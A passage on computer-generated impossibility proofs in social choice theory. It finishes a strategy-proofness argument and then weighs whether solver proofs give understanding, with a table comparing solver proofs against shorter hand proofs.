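In the last row, unanimity also allows ABCDE and ACBED. If the output were ABCDE, the first voter in the third row could get it by reporting ABCED. If it were ACBED, the second voter in the second row could get it with the same lie. The output must therefore be one of the two ballots. These differ in the same way as the original two, so we can again rename the alternatives to make the output ABCDE. The same argument covers the remaining possibility at the first profile, ABCED, after swapping B with C and D with E.

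### Whether computer proofs explain anything

Some object that such proofs give no understanding, and verifying the proofs does not answer this objection. A refutation establishes that the axioms conflict, but a reader may learn nothing from it about why they do or which other axioms would conflict for the same reason. Brandl and colleagues themselves call the solver's proof "completely unlike a hand-written mathematical argument".

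Geist and Peters reply that computer proofs can reveal something new. For example, the computer proof of the no-show paradox uses a symmetry that Moulin's original proof lacked. Researchers can also weaken an axiom and run the search again to find which part of it causes the conflict. Brandl and colleagues add that computer searches may lead researchers to related, perhaps stronger theorems with more intuitive proofs.

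The record is mixed:

| Impossibility | Proof from the solver | Shorter proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery rules | 47 profiles, 14 pages | 13 profiles, less than two pages |
| Majority-consistent ranking rules, 4 alternatives | Nearly 100 profiles, for 3 or 4 voters | 12 profiles, for 9 voters |
| Anonymous and unanimous ranking rules, 5 alternatives, 2 voters | About 200 profiles, more than 20 pages | Not found |
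| Anonymous and unanimous ranking rules, 4 alternatives, 4 voters | Thousands of profiles, no readable version | Not found |

Brandl and colleagues first presented the theorem in the first row, and eight years later *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* gave a proof that a patient reader can check by hand. The length of the solver's proof was therefore a poor guide to how complicated the theorem is, and short proofs may also exist for the theorems in the last two rows.

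The shorter proof in the second row covers fewer cases. Lederer chose nine voters to keep the argument simple, and only the computer proof shows that the impossibility begins at three voters.

The objection still holds for the last two rows. Even the readable version for two voters applies strategy-proofness more than 3,000 times. Lederer offers it so that readers can inspect some of the steps and gain confidence in the method, and relies on Isabelle for the rest. The proof gives no general reason for the conflict, so it is little help in judging whether the theorem would still hold if voters compared rankings by something other than the Kemeny distance.
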